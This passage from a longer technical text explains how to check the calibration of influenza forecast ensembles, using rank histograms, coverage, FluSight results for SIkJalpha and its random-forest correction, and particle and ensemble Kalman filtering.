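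A rank histogram uses every trajectory. For each past forecast, the forecaster sorts the trajectories by their values for the target week and notes where the actual count falls among them. With four trajectories at 280, 306, 377 and 386 admissions, there are five possible positions, from below all the trajectories to above all of them. If the actual count comes from the same distribution as the trajectories, each position has a chance of 1/5, and a bar chart of the positions over many forecasts should be flat.

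Even with a perfect ensemble of four curves, the actual count will fall outside their range two times in five. With 60 curves, this should happen in only 2 forecasts out of 61, or about 3%.

If the curves are too close together, too many counts land at the two ends and the chart is U-shaped. If they are too far apart, the middle bars are the tallest. A chart that slopes to one side is a sign of bias. If most counts land above most of the curves, the forecasts were too low. An ensemble that is too wide in quiet weeks and too narrow in surges may have a nearly flat chart because the two faults cancel out. Separate charts for periods of growth and decline can help reveal this.

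Another test compares the spread with the size of the errors. Suppose the actual count $y$ and the values of the $n$ trajectories are independent draws from one distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The ensemble mean $\bar{x}$ then has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, and its expected squared error is

$$E\big[(y-\bar{x})^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = \frac{n+1}{n}\,\sigma^2$$

In a reliable ensemble of $n$ trajectories, the average squared error of the ensemble mean equals the average sample variance of the trajectories (with divisor $n-1$) times $(n+1)/n$. This factor adds 25% for four trajectories but less than 2% for 60. It is only approximate for a grid of settings, because the trajectories are not independent draws.

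In the four-trajectory example, the forecasts for next week were 188, 193, 203 and 204, which have a variance of about 61. The rule allows an average squared error of 61 × 1.25, or about 76. Poisson noise alone would produce an average squared error of about 197, so ensembles like this one would fail the test even if their means were exactly right.

A forecaster can also group past forecasts by their spread and compare the two averages within each group. This tests whether forecasts with a wider spread tend to have larger errors. A few huge misses can dominate an average of squared errors, whereas coverage counts every miss equally, however large.

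### SIkJα in the 2021–22 season

FluSight's evaluations report coverage and WIS. In the 2021–22 season, teams forecast hospital admissions for the first time, instead of visits to doctors for influenza-like illness. Every Monday from January to June 2022, they submitted 23 quantiles for each state, Washington D.C. and Puerto Rico, for one to four weeks ahead. For that season, *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) scores only the 18 weeks of forecasts from 21 February, because hospitals did not have to report influenza admissions until 2 February.

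The plain SIkJα entry took its quantiles from the 60 trajectories described earlier, with no machine-learning correction. These are its results next to those of two mechanistic models, FluSight's baseline and the multi-model ensemble:

| Model | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGroup-SIkJalpha | 18% | 46% | 1.70 |
| MOBS-GLEAM | 32% | 63% | 1.02 |
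| PSI-DICE | 43% | 82% | 0.83 |
| FluSight baseline | 49% | 83% | 1.00 |
| FluSight ensemble | 48% | 86% | 0.82 |

A relative WIS above 1 means the forecast scored worse than the baseline, which uses no epidemiology. The baseline's median is last week's count, and its intervals come from past week-to-week changes.

SIkJα made 3,744 forecasts for states and territories. About 2,000 of the actual counts fell outside its 95% intervals, when fewer than 200 should have. The forecasts were not independent, since influenza often rises in many states at once and the same bad week affects forecasts made on four different Mondays. But the shortfall in coverage is too large to be explained by bad luck in a few places. SIkJα had the third-lowest 95% coverage of the 23 models and a better WIS than the baseline in only one of the 52 jurisdictions.

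The two coverage figures also give a rough version of the rank histogram. The 50% interval contained 18% of the counts, instead of 50%. Another 28% fell outside that interval but within the 95% interval, instead of 45%. The remaining 54% fell outside the 95% interval, instead of 5%. This is a steep U shape, although the coverage figures do not show how the misses divided between the two ends.

### The size of the missing errors

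A simple calculation turns coverage into an estimate of how much the ensemble left out. Suppose the forecast distribution is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose too that the actual count is subject to further errors that the ensemble does not include, and that these are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. The variance of the total error is then $\sigma^2+\tau^2$. The forecaster's 95% interval still extends only $1.96\sigma$ to each side, so its coverage is

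$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2/\sigma^2}}\right)-1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Replacing 1.96 with 0.674 or 1.645 gives the coverage of the 50% or 90% interval:

| $\tau/\sigma$ | 50% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| 1 | 37% | 76% | 83% |
| 2 | 24% | 54% | 62% |
| 3 | 17% | 40% | 46% |
| 6 | 9% | 21% | 25% |
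| 7 | 8% | 18% | 22% |

A ratio of 3 gives 17% and 46%, close to the 18% and 46% that Mathis and colleagues found for SIkJα. By this estimate, the missing errors were three times as large as the spread, and the intervals would have needed to be $\sqrt{10}$ (about 3.2) times as wide.

A single number would not necessarily have matched both coverage figures, 18% for the 50% intervals and 46% for the 95% intervals. If the forecasts had always been too high by the same number of standard deviations, 46% coverage for the 95% intervals would imply only 8% for the 50% intervals. If the forecasts had been perfectly calibrated in some weeks and missed completely in the others, 18% coverage for the 50% intervals would imply 34% for the 95% intervals. Errors that vary in size and direction fit the figures better than either of these patterns, although other mixtures could fit as well.

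SIkJα's poor WIS came mainly from its median forecasts, whose error was 1.6 times the baseline's (38.6 admissions against 24.1). Its intervals were also much too narrow, but in the normal case with a ratio of 3, widening them to the correct size would lower the WIS by only about 14%. That would have left SIkJα with a relative WIS of around 1.5.

### What the missing errors contain

τ stands for everything the trajectories leave out, including random noise in weekly counts, faulty or incomplete data, bias, uncertainty about settings that the team held fixed, and structural error. A ratio of 3 therefore does not measure how wrong the model's equations are.

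*Random Forest of Epidemiological Models for Influenza Forecasting* gives two reasons for the poor results. The first is that, until late January 2022, the program treated reported hospital admissions as complete counts, even though many hospitals in some states were not yet reporting. Errors were high before the team changed the code to divide each count by the share of hospitals that had reported, so that 80 admissions from 80% of hospitals became 100.

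This cannot directly explain the figures of Mathis and colleagues, who started scoring about a month later. The older data may still have made the later forecasts somewhat worse, because with α at 0.98, the counts from 18 January still had half the weight of the newest counts on 21 February. The correction also assumes that the missing hospitals had as many influenza patients, on average, as those that reported.

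The other reason is that SIkJα projected an increase in April that was much larger than the actual rise in admissions. The team noticed the discrepancy but did not change the model, partly because it wanted to test a system that ran without human intervention. The team says the high errors late in the season skewed the evaluation against the model.

The scores partly support this. When Mathis and colleagues took logarithms of the counts, which reduces the influence of very large misses, SIkJα's relative WIS fell from 1.70 to 1.24. But its 95% intervals covered less than 90% of the counts every week at all four horizons. Its forecasts were overconfident all season, and this hurt its score more in April.

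Coverage at different horizons provides another clue:

| Weeks ahead | SIkJα | MOBS-GLEAM | PSI-DICE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 71% | 89% | 82% |
| 2 | 46% | 66% | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | 48% | 60% | 78% | 82% |
| 4 | 48% | 56% | 77% | 82% |

Most models' coverage fell at longer horizons, but SIkJα's was lowest at one week. SIkJα's pattern would be expected if observation noise was left out, since that omission harms short forecasts most. In the four-trajectory example, Poisson noise alone gives a τ/σ of about 2 for next week, which would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about 62%.

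Noise explains much less at four weeks, where the ratio in the example is only about 0.4, while SIkJα's 48% coverage implies a ratio of 2.9. If SIkJα's trajectories spread out over time as the example's do, the missing errors must have grown almost as quickly, which is faster than Poisson noise grows. In that case, most of the four-week error must have come from the other sources, such as bias or changes in transmission.

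Some of it may have come from settings that the team could have varied. Fixing α, for instance, left out the uncertainty about how much weight to give recent data. The sampled transmission rates did allow for estimation error. The team drew them evenly from 95% confidence intervals, which makes them slightly more spread out than the estimated error. But standard confidence intervals assume that each day's error is independent of the day before, so they are too narrow if the counts stay above or below the fitted curve for several days in a row.

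### Earlier seasons

The same paper tested SIkJα on data from the 2017, 2018 and 2019 challenges, when teams forecast visits for influenza-like illness. For each week, the program used only data up to that point. This test used the 30-trajectory design, which has five values of α but no sampling error in the rates. Coverage was even lower than in 2022:

| Challenge | 50% intervals | 90% intervals | Implied $\tau/\sigma$ |
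|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9% | 21% | About 6 |
| 2018 | 9% | 22% | About 6 |
| 2019 | 7% | 18% | 7 to 8 |

(The paper gives the same 50% coverage for 2017 and 2018 to six decimal places, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

Dante, a Bayesian model from Los Alamos National Laboratory, did much better in 2018. Its 50% and 90% intervals covered 52% and 86% of observed values, and its average error was about a third smaller than SIkJα's.

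The SIkJα team points out that it had adapted its model to hospital admissions and kept the range of settings it had chosen for 2022. This is a plausible explanation. The three values of μ, for example, imply 50 to 200 infections per admission, which would be far too many per doctor visit. With such values, the model would run out of susceptible people much too early. All 30 trajectories would share this error, so the spread between them would not reveal it.

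The retrospective results are therefore weaker evidence than the 2022 results about how well SIkJα models hospital admissions. They are good evidence that an ensemble can be extremely overconfident when a modeller applies it to a new kind of data without reconsidering its settings. Adding values of α did not fix the overconfidence, although the two tests differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of α.

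### Single models that did better

PSI-DICE, a single mechanistic model from the company Predictive Science, was less overconfident than SIkJα. Mathis and colleagues describe it as a compartmental model, which moves people between groups as the SIR model does, with stochastic simulations. In 2021–22, its 95% intervals covered 82% of the counts, only four percentage points less than the ensemble of all teams' models, and its relative WIS was almost the same as the ensemble's.

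The evaluation cannot confirm that the stochastic simulations are responsible. They add chance events that SIkJα's smooth curves lack, but the two models also differ in their equations, their fitting methods and the accuracy of their medians.

PSI-DICE was still too confident. Its 50% coverage implies a τ/σ of about 0.6 and its 95% coverage implies about 1.1, so no single value fits both. This is probably because its errors have fatter tails than a normal distribution, so its intervals were nearly wide enough for most weeks but far too narrow for a few. Its 95% intervals covered at least 90% of jurisdictions in 7 of the 18 weeks at one week ahead, and in none at four weeks ahead.

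MOBS-GLEAM, a mechanistic model from a group at Northeastern University, did considerably worse in that season, with 63% coverage. A year later it had the best relative WIS of all 18 models, at 0.61, and its 95% coverage rose to 78%. A model's coverage in one season therefore does not reliably predict its coverage in the next. The random-forest version of SIkJα reached 95% coverage in 2021–22, so not every model built on SIkJα shares the plain version's failure.

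A forecast can have good coverage and still be inaccurate. In 2022–23, PSI-DICE and another mechanistic model, JHU_IDD-CovidSP, both had coverage of 48% and 80% at the two levels. PSI-DICE had a relative WIS of 0.70, while JHU_IDD-CovidSP had 1.88 because its median forecasts missed by nearly three times as much.

### Later seasons

Later evaluations show that other forecasts were overconfident too, so plain SIkJα differed from them largely in degree. Plain SIkJα does not appear in the 2022–23 results. That season began early, and admissions rose steeply through October and November. The multi-model ensemble's 95% intervals contained the actual admissions in only 29% of jurisdictions in the worst week for one-week forecasts, and in 15% in the worst week for four-week forecasts. Only one model, "humanjudgment", stayed above 80% coverage from October to January, and it submitted too few forecasts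 to qualify for the main analysis.

Coverage was better in the next two seasons. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, found that the ensemble's 95% intervals for states and territories covered 92% of counts in 2023–24 and 91% in 2024–25, compared with 86% and 78% for the baseline's. According to the CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, nine of the models it assessed, including the ensemble, had coverage above 90% in 2023–24. Coverage was lowest on 30 December 2023, when admissions peaked.

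Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the 2024–25 season and concluded that most individual models were still too narrow, with extreme quantiles set too close together. Its *season summary 2025* also reports that errors were about twice as large around the peak as before or after it. Many forecasts, including some of the best, predicted the decline too early. PSI-PROF, from the same team as PSI-DICE, had the best average WIS.

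*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) compared ten seasons of entries and found that no type of model was consistently the most accurate, so it is not obvious that mechanistic models as a group forecast worse than others. Statistical models generally did better when the target was influenza-like illness, but there has been no consistent difference since the target changed to hospital admissions. Teams that had taken part for more years tended to be more accurate, which suggests that experience with the data matters too.

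The ensemble had the same weak points in the 2025–26 season, when weekly admissions peaked at more than 40,000 in the last week of December. It ranked seventh of 39 models and was one of 12 that beat the baseline in every jurisdiction, according to the CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026). But its national 50% and 95% intervals both missed the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January.

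## Correcting the trajectories with a random forest

In *Random Forest of Epidemiological Models for Influenza Forecasting*, Majd Al Aawar and Ajitesh Srivastava use machine learning to look for patterns in SIkJα's errors and correct for them. For example, a model's past forecasts might have been accurate in quiet weeks but much too high whenever admissions started to climb. Widening all of its intervals by the same factor would ignore this pattern.

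### Decision trees and random forests

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. A computer builds it from past cases, each with some inputs and a known outcome. Here are six invented cases, in weekly admissions per million people:

| Case | SIkJα forecast for four weeks ahead | Admissions at the time | Actual admissions four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 22 |
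| B | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 65 | 41 |
| D | 120 | 60 | 70 |
| E | 160 | 100 | 110 |
| F | 200 | 75 | 78 |

The computer tries every possible question about every input. It keeps the one that splits the cases into the two groups with the most similar outcomes, measured by the sum of the outcomes' squared distances from their group's mean. The best first question here is whether the SIkJα forecast is above 90, which reduces this sum from about 5,600 to 1,078. Among cases D, E and F, the best next question is whether current admissions are above 88, which separates E from the other two.

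Now suppose SIkJα forecasts 180 admissions when the current number is 70. The tree groups this case with D and F and predicts the average of their outcomes, which is 74. The large correction comes from two past cases in which SIkJα's forecasts of steep growth were far too high.

A single tree is unstable because removing one case can change its questions. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each built from a random resample of the cases. Each question can usually draw on only a random selection of the inputs.

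### From 30 trajectories to one forecast

For every past week and every region, Al Aawar and Srivastava run SIkJα with all 30 combinations of settings, using only data from before the forecast date. For example, the four-week-ahead forecasts for the first week of February use data up to the first week of January. The random forest takes these forecasts as inputs, along with the latest week's admissions, the previous week's admissions and the region's population, with the counts scaled by population. The outcome it learns to predict is the number of admissions that followed.

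They then train four forests, one for each horizon from one to four weeks. Each has 56 trees, because adding more barely changed the results. To make a new forecast, the program runs the 30 current trajectories, passes them through the trees, and averages the trees' predictions to get the point forecast. Generating all the past trajectories took about 75 minutes on a laptop, but only has to be done once. The weekly update took about four minutes.

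The forecast quantiles also come from the set of trees. They can be found by ranking the trees' 56 predictions, or by using a quantile regression forest, which pools the individual past outcomes from the groups in which the new case falls. The second method usually gives wider intervals because it keeps the individual outcomes, 70 and 78 in the example, instead of their average.

With either method, the width of the interval comes from past outcomes. Even if all 30 trajectories agreed on 180 admissions, the interval would be wide if the outcomes of similar past cases had varied a lot. The spread of the trajectories affects the width only indirectly. For instance, one question about a high trajectory and another about a low one can together separate cases with a wide spread from cases with a narrow one.

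The forest has about ten distinct past epidemics to learn from, each copied some 50 times. For the seasons from 2009 to 2019, the team used data from FluSurv-NET, a network of hospitals in 14 states. It scaled the network's total up to the whole country by population, then divided the national figure among the states, also by population. Every state therefore has the same epidemic curve per person in those seasons. The 30 trajectories, measured per person, are also the same in every state because the SIkJα equations scale with population. Differences between states appear only in the current season's data.

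### Predicting the error of a single forecast

Srivastava had already used a simpler version to forecast COVID-19 for a hub covering Germany and Poland, as he describes in *The Variations of SIkJalpha Model for COVID-19 Forecasting and Scenario Projections*. It starts from one SIkJα forecast $y$ for each horizon and writes the actual count as

$$\bar{y} = y + e$$

A forest of 100 trees predicts the error $e$ from this week's count, last week's count, the region's population and $y$. If $y$ is 180 and the forest predicts 10% and 90% quantiles of −110 and +10 for $e$, the 80% interval runs from 70 to 190. A single trajectory has no spread, so all of the uncertainty comes from past errors.

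Predicting errors rather than admissions has an advantage when an epidemic is larger than any before it. A tree that predicts admissions directly can only return averages of the outcomes it was built from, so it can never forecast more admissions per person than the highest figure in its training data. A forest that predicts errors cannot make a correction larger than the largest error in its training data, but the corrected forecast can still rise with $y$.

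The error-predicting forest used only the last 35 days of data, from all regions. This lets it adapt quickly, but less quickly than one might expect from a 35-day window, because the four-week forecasts whose outcomes fall in that window were made four to nine weeks ago. If the epidemic was growing then and is shrinking now, the forest may correct the current forecast in the wrong direction.

### Results in real time

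The team entered the influenza forest in FluSight as SGroup-RandomForest. In 2021–22, according to Mathis and colleagues, it had a relative WIS of 0.91 and ranked fifth of 23 entries. The uncorrected SIkJα entry had a relative WIS of 1.70. The forest's 50% intervals covered 47% of the counts and its 95% intervals covered 95%, so it was almost perfectly calibrated.

The correction removed SIkJα's large errors, but the forest's median forecasts were hardly better than the baseline, which used last week's count. Their average error was 23.9 admissions, against 24.1 for the baseline. The forest's better WIS came mostly from its intervals.

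In 2022–23, the relative WIS improved to 0.82, but this ranked only eighth of 18 entries because many other models also improved. The 50% intervals covered 53% of the counts, but the 95% intervals covered only 84%, so the intervals were wide enough for ordinary weeks but too narrow for extreme ones. Under the normal approximation used for plain SIkJα, the 50% interval coverage implies no missing errors, while the 95% interval coverage implies missing errors about as large as the forecast's spread.

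That season was hard to forecast. Only two entries had higher 95% coverage than the forest, and the multi-model ensemble's coverage also fell, from 86% to 81%. The forest's overconfidence was therefore mild compared with that of other entries, though it had not been overconfident the year before.

### The retrospective version

The best-known results for the method come from a later version, which the team ran on the 2022 season after the fact. These are the paper's figures for forecasts from January to June:

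| Forecast | When made | Average error | WIS | 50% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SIkJα | Real time | 37.2 | 25.5 | 18% | 45% |
| Random forest, as submitted | Real time | 22.6 | 15.1 | 42% | 86% |
| FluSight baseline | Real time | 20.8 | 14.6 | 52% | 80% |
| FluSight ensemble | Real time | 19.3 | 13.0 | 42% | 77% |
| Random forest, final design | Retrospective | 14.1 | 9.64 | 65% | 97% |

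The paper's introduction says that the team's approach outperformed the FluSight ensemble in real time, but its own results contradict this. The submitted forest had a worse WIS than both the ensemble and the baseline over this period, and only the retrospective version ranked first. Mathis and colleagues find that the submitted forest beat the baseline, but they start scoring in late February, which leaves out the difficult first weeks.

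The retrospective test did not let the forest use future counts, since the team retrained it each week on the data up to that point. But the design itself reflects what the team learned during the season. The team made three changes:

- In late January, it began to adjust admissions for the share of hospitals reporting.
- In April, it added the five values of α, which increased the number of trajectories from 6 to 30.
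- In late May, it removed records of doctor visits for influenza-like illness from the training data, because they made the forecasts too high.

The last change came roughly a month before forecasting ended. Each change could affect only the real-time forecasts made after it, whereas the retrospective version included all three changes from the start.

Using revised data could also make the results of a retrospective test look better than they would have been in real time, but the effect here was probably small. Mathis and colleagues report that 94% of that season's updates to state and territory counts changed the count by fewer than 10 admissions.

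The next season is a fairer test of the final design, if the team kept that design as planned. In the retrospective 2022 results, the forest's WIS was 26% lower than the FluSight ensemble's. In real time in 2022–23, its relative WIS was slightly higher than the ensemble's, at 0.82 against 0.77. The seasons were very different, so hindsight may not explain the whole reversal, but the real-time figures are the safer guide to the method's performance.

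The retrospective intervals were also too wide. The 50% intervals had 65% coverage, and the 90% intervals had 97%. If the errors were normally distributed, these intervals were about 1.4 and 1.3 times as wide as they needed to be, respectively. One possible reason is that the forest was trained on full winter epidemics, which had large errors, and then used to forecast a milder spring wave.

### What each input contributes

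Al Aawar and Srivastava also ran an ablation study, which removes parts of a method to find out how much each contributes. They trained one forest on the 30 trajectories alone and another on the recent data alone, meaning the last two weekly counts and the population. This table gives the WIS, with the coverage of the 90% intervals in brackets:

| Season | Trajectories alone | Recent data alone | Both |
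|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11.80 (95%) | 11.82 (96%) | 9.64 (97%) |
| 2019 | 321 (76%) | 290 (76%) | 320 (68%) |
| 2018 | 195 (67%) | 169 (80%) | 188 (74%) |
| 2017 | 472 (75%) | 394 (76%) | 438 (64%) |

(The scores for 2017 to 2019 are much higher because the target was doctor visits, so they are not comparable with those for 2022.)

In 2022, the combination scored about 18% better than either part, so the trajectories must contain some information about where the epidemic is heading that two weekly counts do not. But they made almost no difference to coverage. The forest without trajectories had 96% coverage at the 90% level, and its 50% intervals covered 65% of counts, the same as the full version's. The trajectories improved the middle of the forecast, while past outcomes alone were enough to make the intervals wide.

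In the other three seasons, adding the trajectories to the recent data made the WIS 10 to 11% worse. The trajectories were probably poor, since their settings were meant for hospital admissions. The random selection of inputs may partly explain why the forest didn't ignore them. A standard forest considers a random third of the inputs at each question. With 30 trajectories, two recent counts and population as inputs, 44% of questions would have neither count available, and the tree would have to use a poor trajectory or population instead.

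The 2022 ablation is also a reason to be careful with the retrospective ranking. The forest that used only recent data scored 11.82, better than any forecast a team submitted in real time. Two weekly counts and a population figure seem unlikely to be enough to beat more than 20 teams, so hindsight in the design probably helped. However, the old epidemics in the training data may have been a real advantage. *Flusion* (2024) describes the model that came first in FluSight in 2023–24 and attributes its success mainly to training on several kinds of surveillance data from many places at once.

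Flusion's main component uses gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Al Aawar and Srivastava tried a form of boosting too and found it less accurate than the random forest in all four seasons. They suspect it overfitted their noisy daily data. They also had to remove the doctor-visit data because it kept their forecasts too high, whereas Flusion benefited from combining different kinds of data. This suggests the problem was how their program combined the two sources, and that older data of another kind can be useful if handled properly.

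### Which errors a forest can correct

The uncorrected ensemble's range includes a surprising outcome only if some combination of settings produces it. The forest can account for structural error without such a combination, provided that kind of error has already occurred. For example, if SIkJα overshot in past epidemics because its equations left something out, the training data include those overshoots, and the forest can lower the forecast or widen the interval without information about the cause.

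In the spring of 2022, for example, the forest continued to forecast well, even though the model that produced its trajectories greatly overestimated the April rise. The extra values of α, which the team added in April, may have contributed to this.

The corrections the forest can make also depend on its inputs. None of the SIkJα trajectories includes a slowdown when schools close for Christmas. The forest could learn about such a slowdown from ten past Christmases, but the date is not one of its inputs, so it cannot distinguish the week before Christmas from any other week with similar counts and trajectories. It would average the two kinds of week, widening the interval for both without lowering the forecast for Christmas.

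For the same reason, the forest cannot predict errors unlike those in its training data. Suppose SIkJα has usually overshot during periods of growth, and a new strain then spreads faster than the model predicts. The forest would lower forecasts that were already too low. Its intervals would stay as narrow as they were for the old strain, because the training data would include no examples of the new situation. The fall in 95% coverage between its two seasons is consistent with this problem, though two seasons are too few to establish the cause.

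Other methods that learn from past performance have had similar trouble. Frutos and colleagues tested ensembles that gave more weight to the FluSight teams with the best recent scores. A weighted median with weights based on the previous six weeks beat the unweighted ensemble in 2022–23 and 2023–24, both nationally and for the states. In 2024–25, a season with several peaks and rapid changes, it did 8% worse nationally and 1% worse for the states. Weights based on the previous two weeks still helped that season. A long training period provides more evidence, which is useful in a stable season, but it makes the ensemble slower to respond to change.

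*A stacked ensemble method for forecasting influenza-like illness visit volumes* includes a quantile regression forest that forecasts emergency department visits. Over seven seasons, its one-week forecasts had an average logarithmic score of −1.22 (higher is better), slightly better than a linear regression at −1.24 and an empirical Bayes method at −1.27. All three did far worse in 2018–19 than in any other season, and the forest did worst, scoring −2.87 against −2.63 for the linear regression and −2.47 for the empirical Bayes method.

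The correction also discards information, a loss that WIS does not measure. Each horizon has its own forest, so the output is a separate set of quantiles for each week instead of the 30 curves. The quantiles alone are not enough to calculate the chance of a long surge.

### FluSight since 2023

Most of the evidence on how well SGroup-RandomForest forecast hospitalizations in real time for FluSight comes from the two seasons up to spring 2023. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* lists the five models that the CDC ranked best for 2023–24, and SGroup-RandomForest is not among them. According to the CDC, Flusion was the only one of the 28 models evaluated that season to beat the FluSight ensemble.

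The model is missing from three more recent CDC lists of contributors: the 34 forecasts in *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 5, 2025* (2025), the 37 in *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) and the 46 in *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), which covers the week of 11 November. These lists include only forecasts that were eligible for the ensemble in a given week, and teams stop taking part for many reasons, so the absence is not evidence that the method failed. But it suggests that the 2024–25 season, in which Frutos and colleagues found a long training period harmful, can add little to what is known about this forest.

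## Matching simulated trajectories to incoming data

The random forest corrects SIkJα's trajectories using errors from past seasons. A forecaster can also use data from the current season, since each new weekly count is evidence about which trajectories are accurate. GLUE and approximate Bayesian computation compare trajectories with data once, before the forecast begins, while other methods repeat the comparison whenever new data arrive.

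### Reweighting three trajectories

The three trajectories from the GLUE example start from 165 influenza admissions this week and grow by 10%, 20% and 30% a week. This time, each begins with a weight of 1/3. A week later, hospitals report 186 admissions.

The forecaster first has to decide how far a report might stray from a correct trajectory. If these errors are normal with variance $V$, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of a trajectory that predicted $x_i$ by

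$$\exp\left(-\frac{(y-x_i)^2}{2V}\right)$$

where $y$ is the observed count. The forecaster then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. With a standard deviation of 15, so that $V$ is 225, the result is:

| Weekly growth | Prediction | Miss | Multiplier | New weight | Admissions in week four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 181.5 | 4.5 | 0.96 | 52% | 242 |
| 20% | 198 | 12 | 0.73 | 39% | 342 |
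| 30% | 214.5 | 28.5 | 0.16 | 9% | 471 |

The curves are the same as before, but the estimated chance of more than 350 admissions in week four has dropped from 33% to 9%. The 9% figure depends heavily on the assumed error. With a standard deviation of 30 instead of 15, the fastest curve would keep a weight of 25%.

In the last step, resampling, the forecaster draws a new set of trajectories from the old one, with each trajectory's chance of selection equal to its weight, and then counts all the drawn trajectories equally. A draw of 1,000 would contain about 518 copies of the slowest curve, 393 of the middle one and 89 of the fastest. In a draw of only three, the fastest curve would be missing about three times in four.

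### Particle filters

A particle filter runs thousands of simulations, known as particles. The basic version, the bootstrap filter, runs every particle forward to the next observation, weights it by the probability of the new count given that particle's state, and then resamples the particles according to their weights. Each surviving particle continues from its current state.

Resampling works well only if copies of the same particle can later diverge. In a stochastic model, chance infections make them diverge. Two copies of a smooth SIkJα curve would stay identical for the rest of the season unless the forecaster gave them different settings.

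Transmission rates can also vary randomly over time. In *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation*, Temfack and Wyse (2025) let the logarithm of the transmission rate, β, follow a random walk, with one parameter controlling how quickly it can change. Some trajectories therefore slow down and others speed up partway through, unlike those from SIkJα.

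### Ensemble Kalman filters

An ensemble Kalman filter moves the trajectories towards the data instead of choosing among them. If $x_i$ is the count predicted by trajectory $i$, the updated value is

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + K\,(y + v_i - x_i), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+V}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the predictions and $v_i$ is random noise with variance $V$, drawn separately for each trajectory. Without this noise, the updated trajectories would be too close together. The factor $K$ is near 1 if the trajectories differ widely and the data are accurate, and near 0 if the trajectories are similar and the data are noisy.

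A common variant, the ensemble adjustment Kalman filter, avoids the random noise. It moves the mean by the same fraction $K$ and shrinks each prediction's distance from the mean just enough to give the variance that Bayes' rule requires for normal distributions. In the example, $\sigma^2$ is about 272, so $K$ is 0.55. The three predictions become 180, 191 and 203.

The filter also updates unobserved quantities, such as the growth rate, using their covariance with the predicted count. Trajectories with higher growth rates predicted more admissions, so when the filter lowers a trajectory's predicted count, it lowers the growth rate too. The three growth rates fall from 10%, 20% and 30% to about 9%, 16% and 23%.

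The two kinds of filter differ most when the data fall outside the ensemble. If hospitals had reported 260 admissions, a rise of 58%, reweighting would have given the 30% curve 98% of the weight, but it could not have produced a growth rate above 30%. The Kalman update would have changed the growth rates to 34%, 41% and 47%, none of which were in the original set.

Because the ensemble Kalman filter moves trajectories without discarding any, it usually needs fewer of them than a particle filter. But it assumes that the predictions are roughly normal and that unobserved quantities vary linearly with the observed count. Neither assumption holds exactly in an epidemic. Temfack and Wyse replaced the particle filter inside a Bayesian method with an ensemble Kalman filter and obtained similar estimates much faster on simulated data and on US mpox cases from 2022. They warn that their version can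 overstate uncertainty when case counts are very low.

Yang, Karspeck and Shaman (2014), in *Comparison of Filtering Methods for the Modeling and Retrospective Forecasting*, tested three particle filters and three ensemble filters on influenza. All six used the same SIRS model (an SIR model in which immunity wears off), with transmission depending on humidity. Each trajectory had its own numbers of susceptible and infectious people and values for four parameters, including the length of the illness. The data were weekly estimates for 115 US cities over seven seasons, based on Google searches and laboratory tests.

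The six filters forecast the peak week about equally well. The particle filters did slightly better one to five weeks before the peak, while the ensemble filters were better at detecting that a peak had passed. Two of the particle methods estimated their parameters from the whole record instead of revising them each week, and were worse at reproducing seasons with several waves.

### How an ensemble collapses

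Suppose that the count in the second week of the example is 202, close to what 10% growth would give. Without resampling, the slowest curve's weight rises to 96%, the middle curve's falls to 4% and the fastest has practically none. The effective sample size measures this concentration:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective number of trajectories was 3 at the start, when the weights were equal. It fell to 2.3 after the first weekly count and to 1.1 after the second, so one trajectory now has almost all the weight.

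*A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) calls this concentration "weight degeneracy" and distinguishes it from "sample impoverishment", which resampling can cause. Resampling makes the weights equal again but leaves many duplicate particles. According to *A review of sequential Monte Carlo methods for real-time disease modeling* (2024), the usual compromise is to resample only when the effective sample size gets too low.

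Resampling causes a worse problem for estimates of the past. If the filter copies each particle's whole history, after many rounds nearly all the particles share the same few early histories. *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (2025) therefore resamples only the most recent steps, far enough back to cover the longest reporting delay and the longest gap between successive cases in a chain of infection.

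A narrow ensemble is correct if the data have ruled out the other trajectories, but it is dangerous if the epidemic then changes. *A simple modification for improving inference of non-linear dynamical systems* (Yang and Shaman, 2014) gives the example of a new influenza strain that becomes dominant in midseason. More people are suddenly susceptible, but by then a particle filter may have eliminated every particle with high susceptibility. An ensemble Kalman filter can collapse too. As its trajectories converge, $\sigma^2$ and therefore $K$ become small, so new data barely change the trajectories.

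Two standard remedies, regularization and inflation, spread out all the trajectories slightly. Yang and Shaman instead made large changes to a few. After each weekly update, they reset the susceptible share in a random 2% of the trajectories to between 50% and 60% of the population. A particle filter soon drops most of these outliers, but if a new strain arrives, some will fit the new data and the filter can multiply them.

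They tested the change on the same six filters and 115 cities. They ran each filter 4,740 times, and 75% to 95% of these runs fitted the observed epidemic curve more closely than the unmodified filter did. Forecasts of the peak week improved overall, most clearly in seasons with several waves, although one particle method got worse at some points early in the season and shortly before the peak. The modified particle filters needed only 3,000 particles instead of 10,000.

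These were retrospective tests of accuracy, and a more accurate ensemble can still be too narrow. The remedy also depends on the modeller guessing what might change. The outliers have high susceptibility because the team had a new strain in mind, so they would not help much if transmission suddenly fell.

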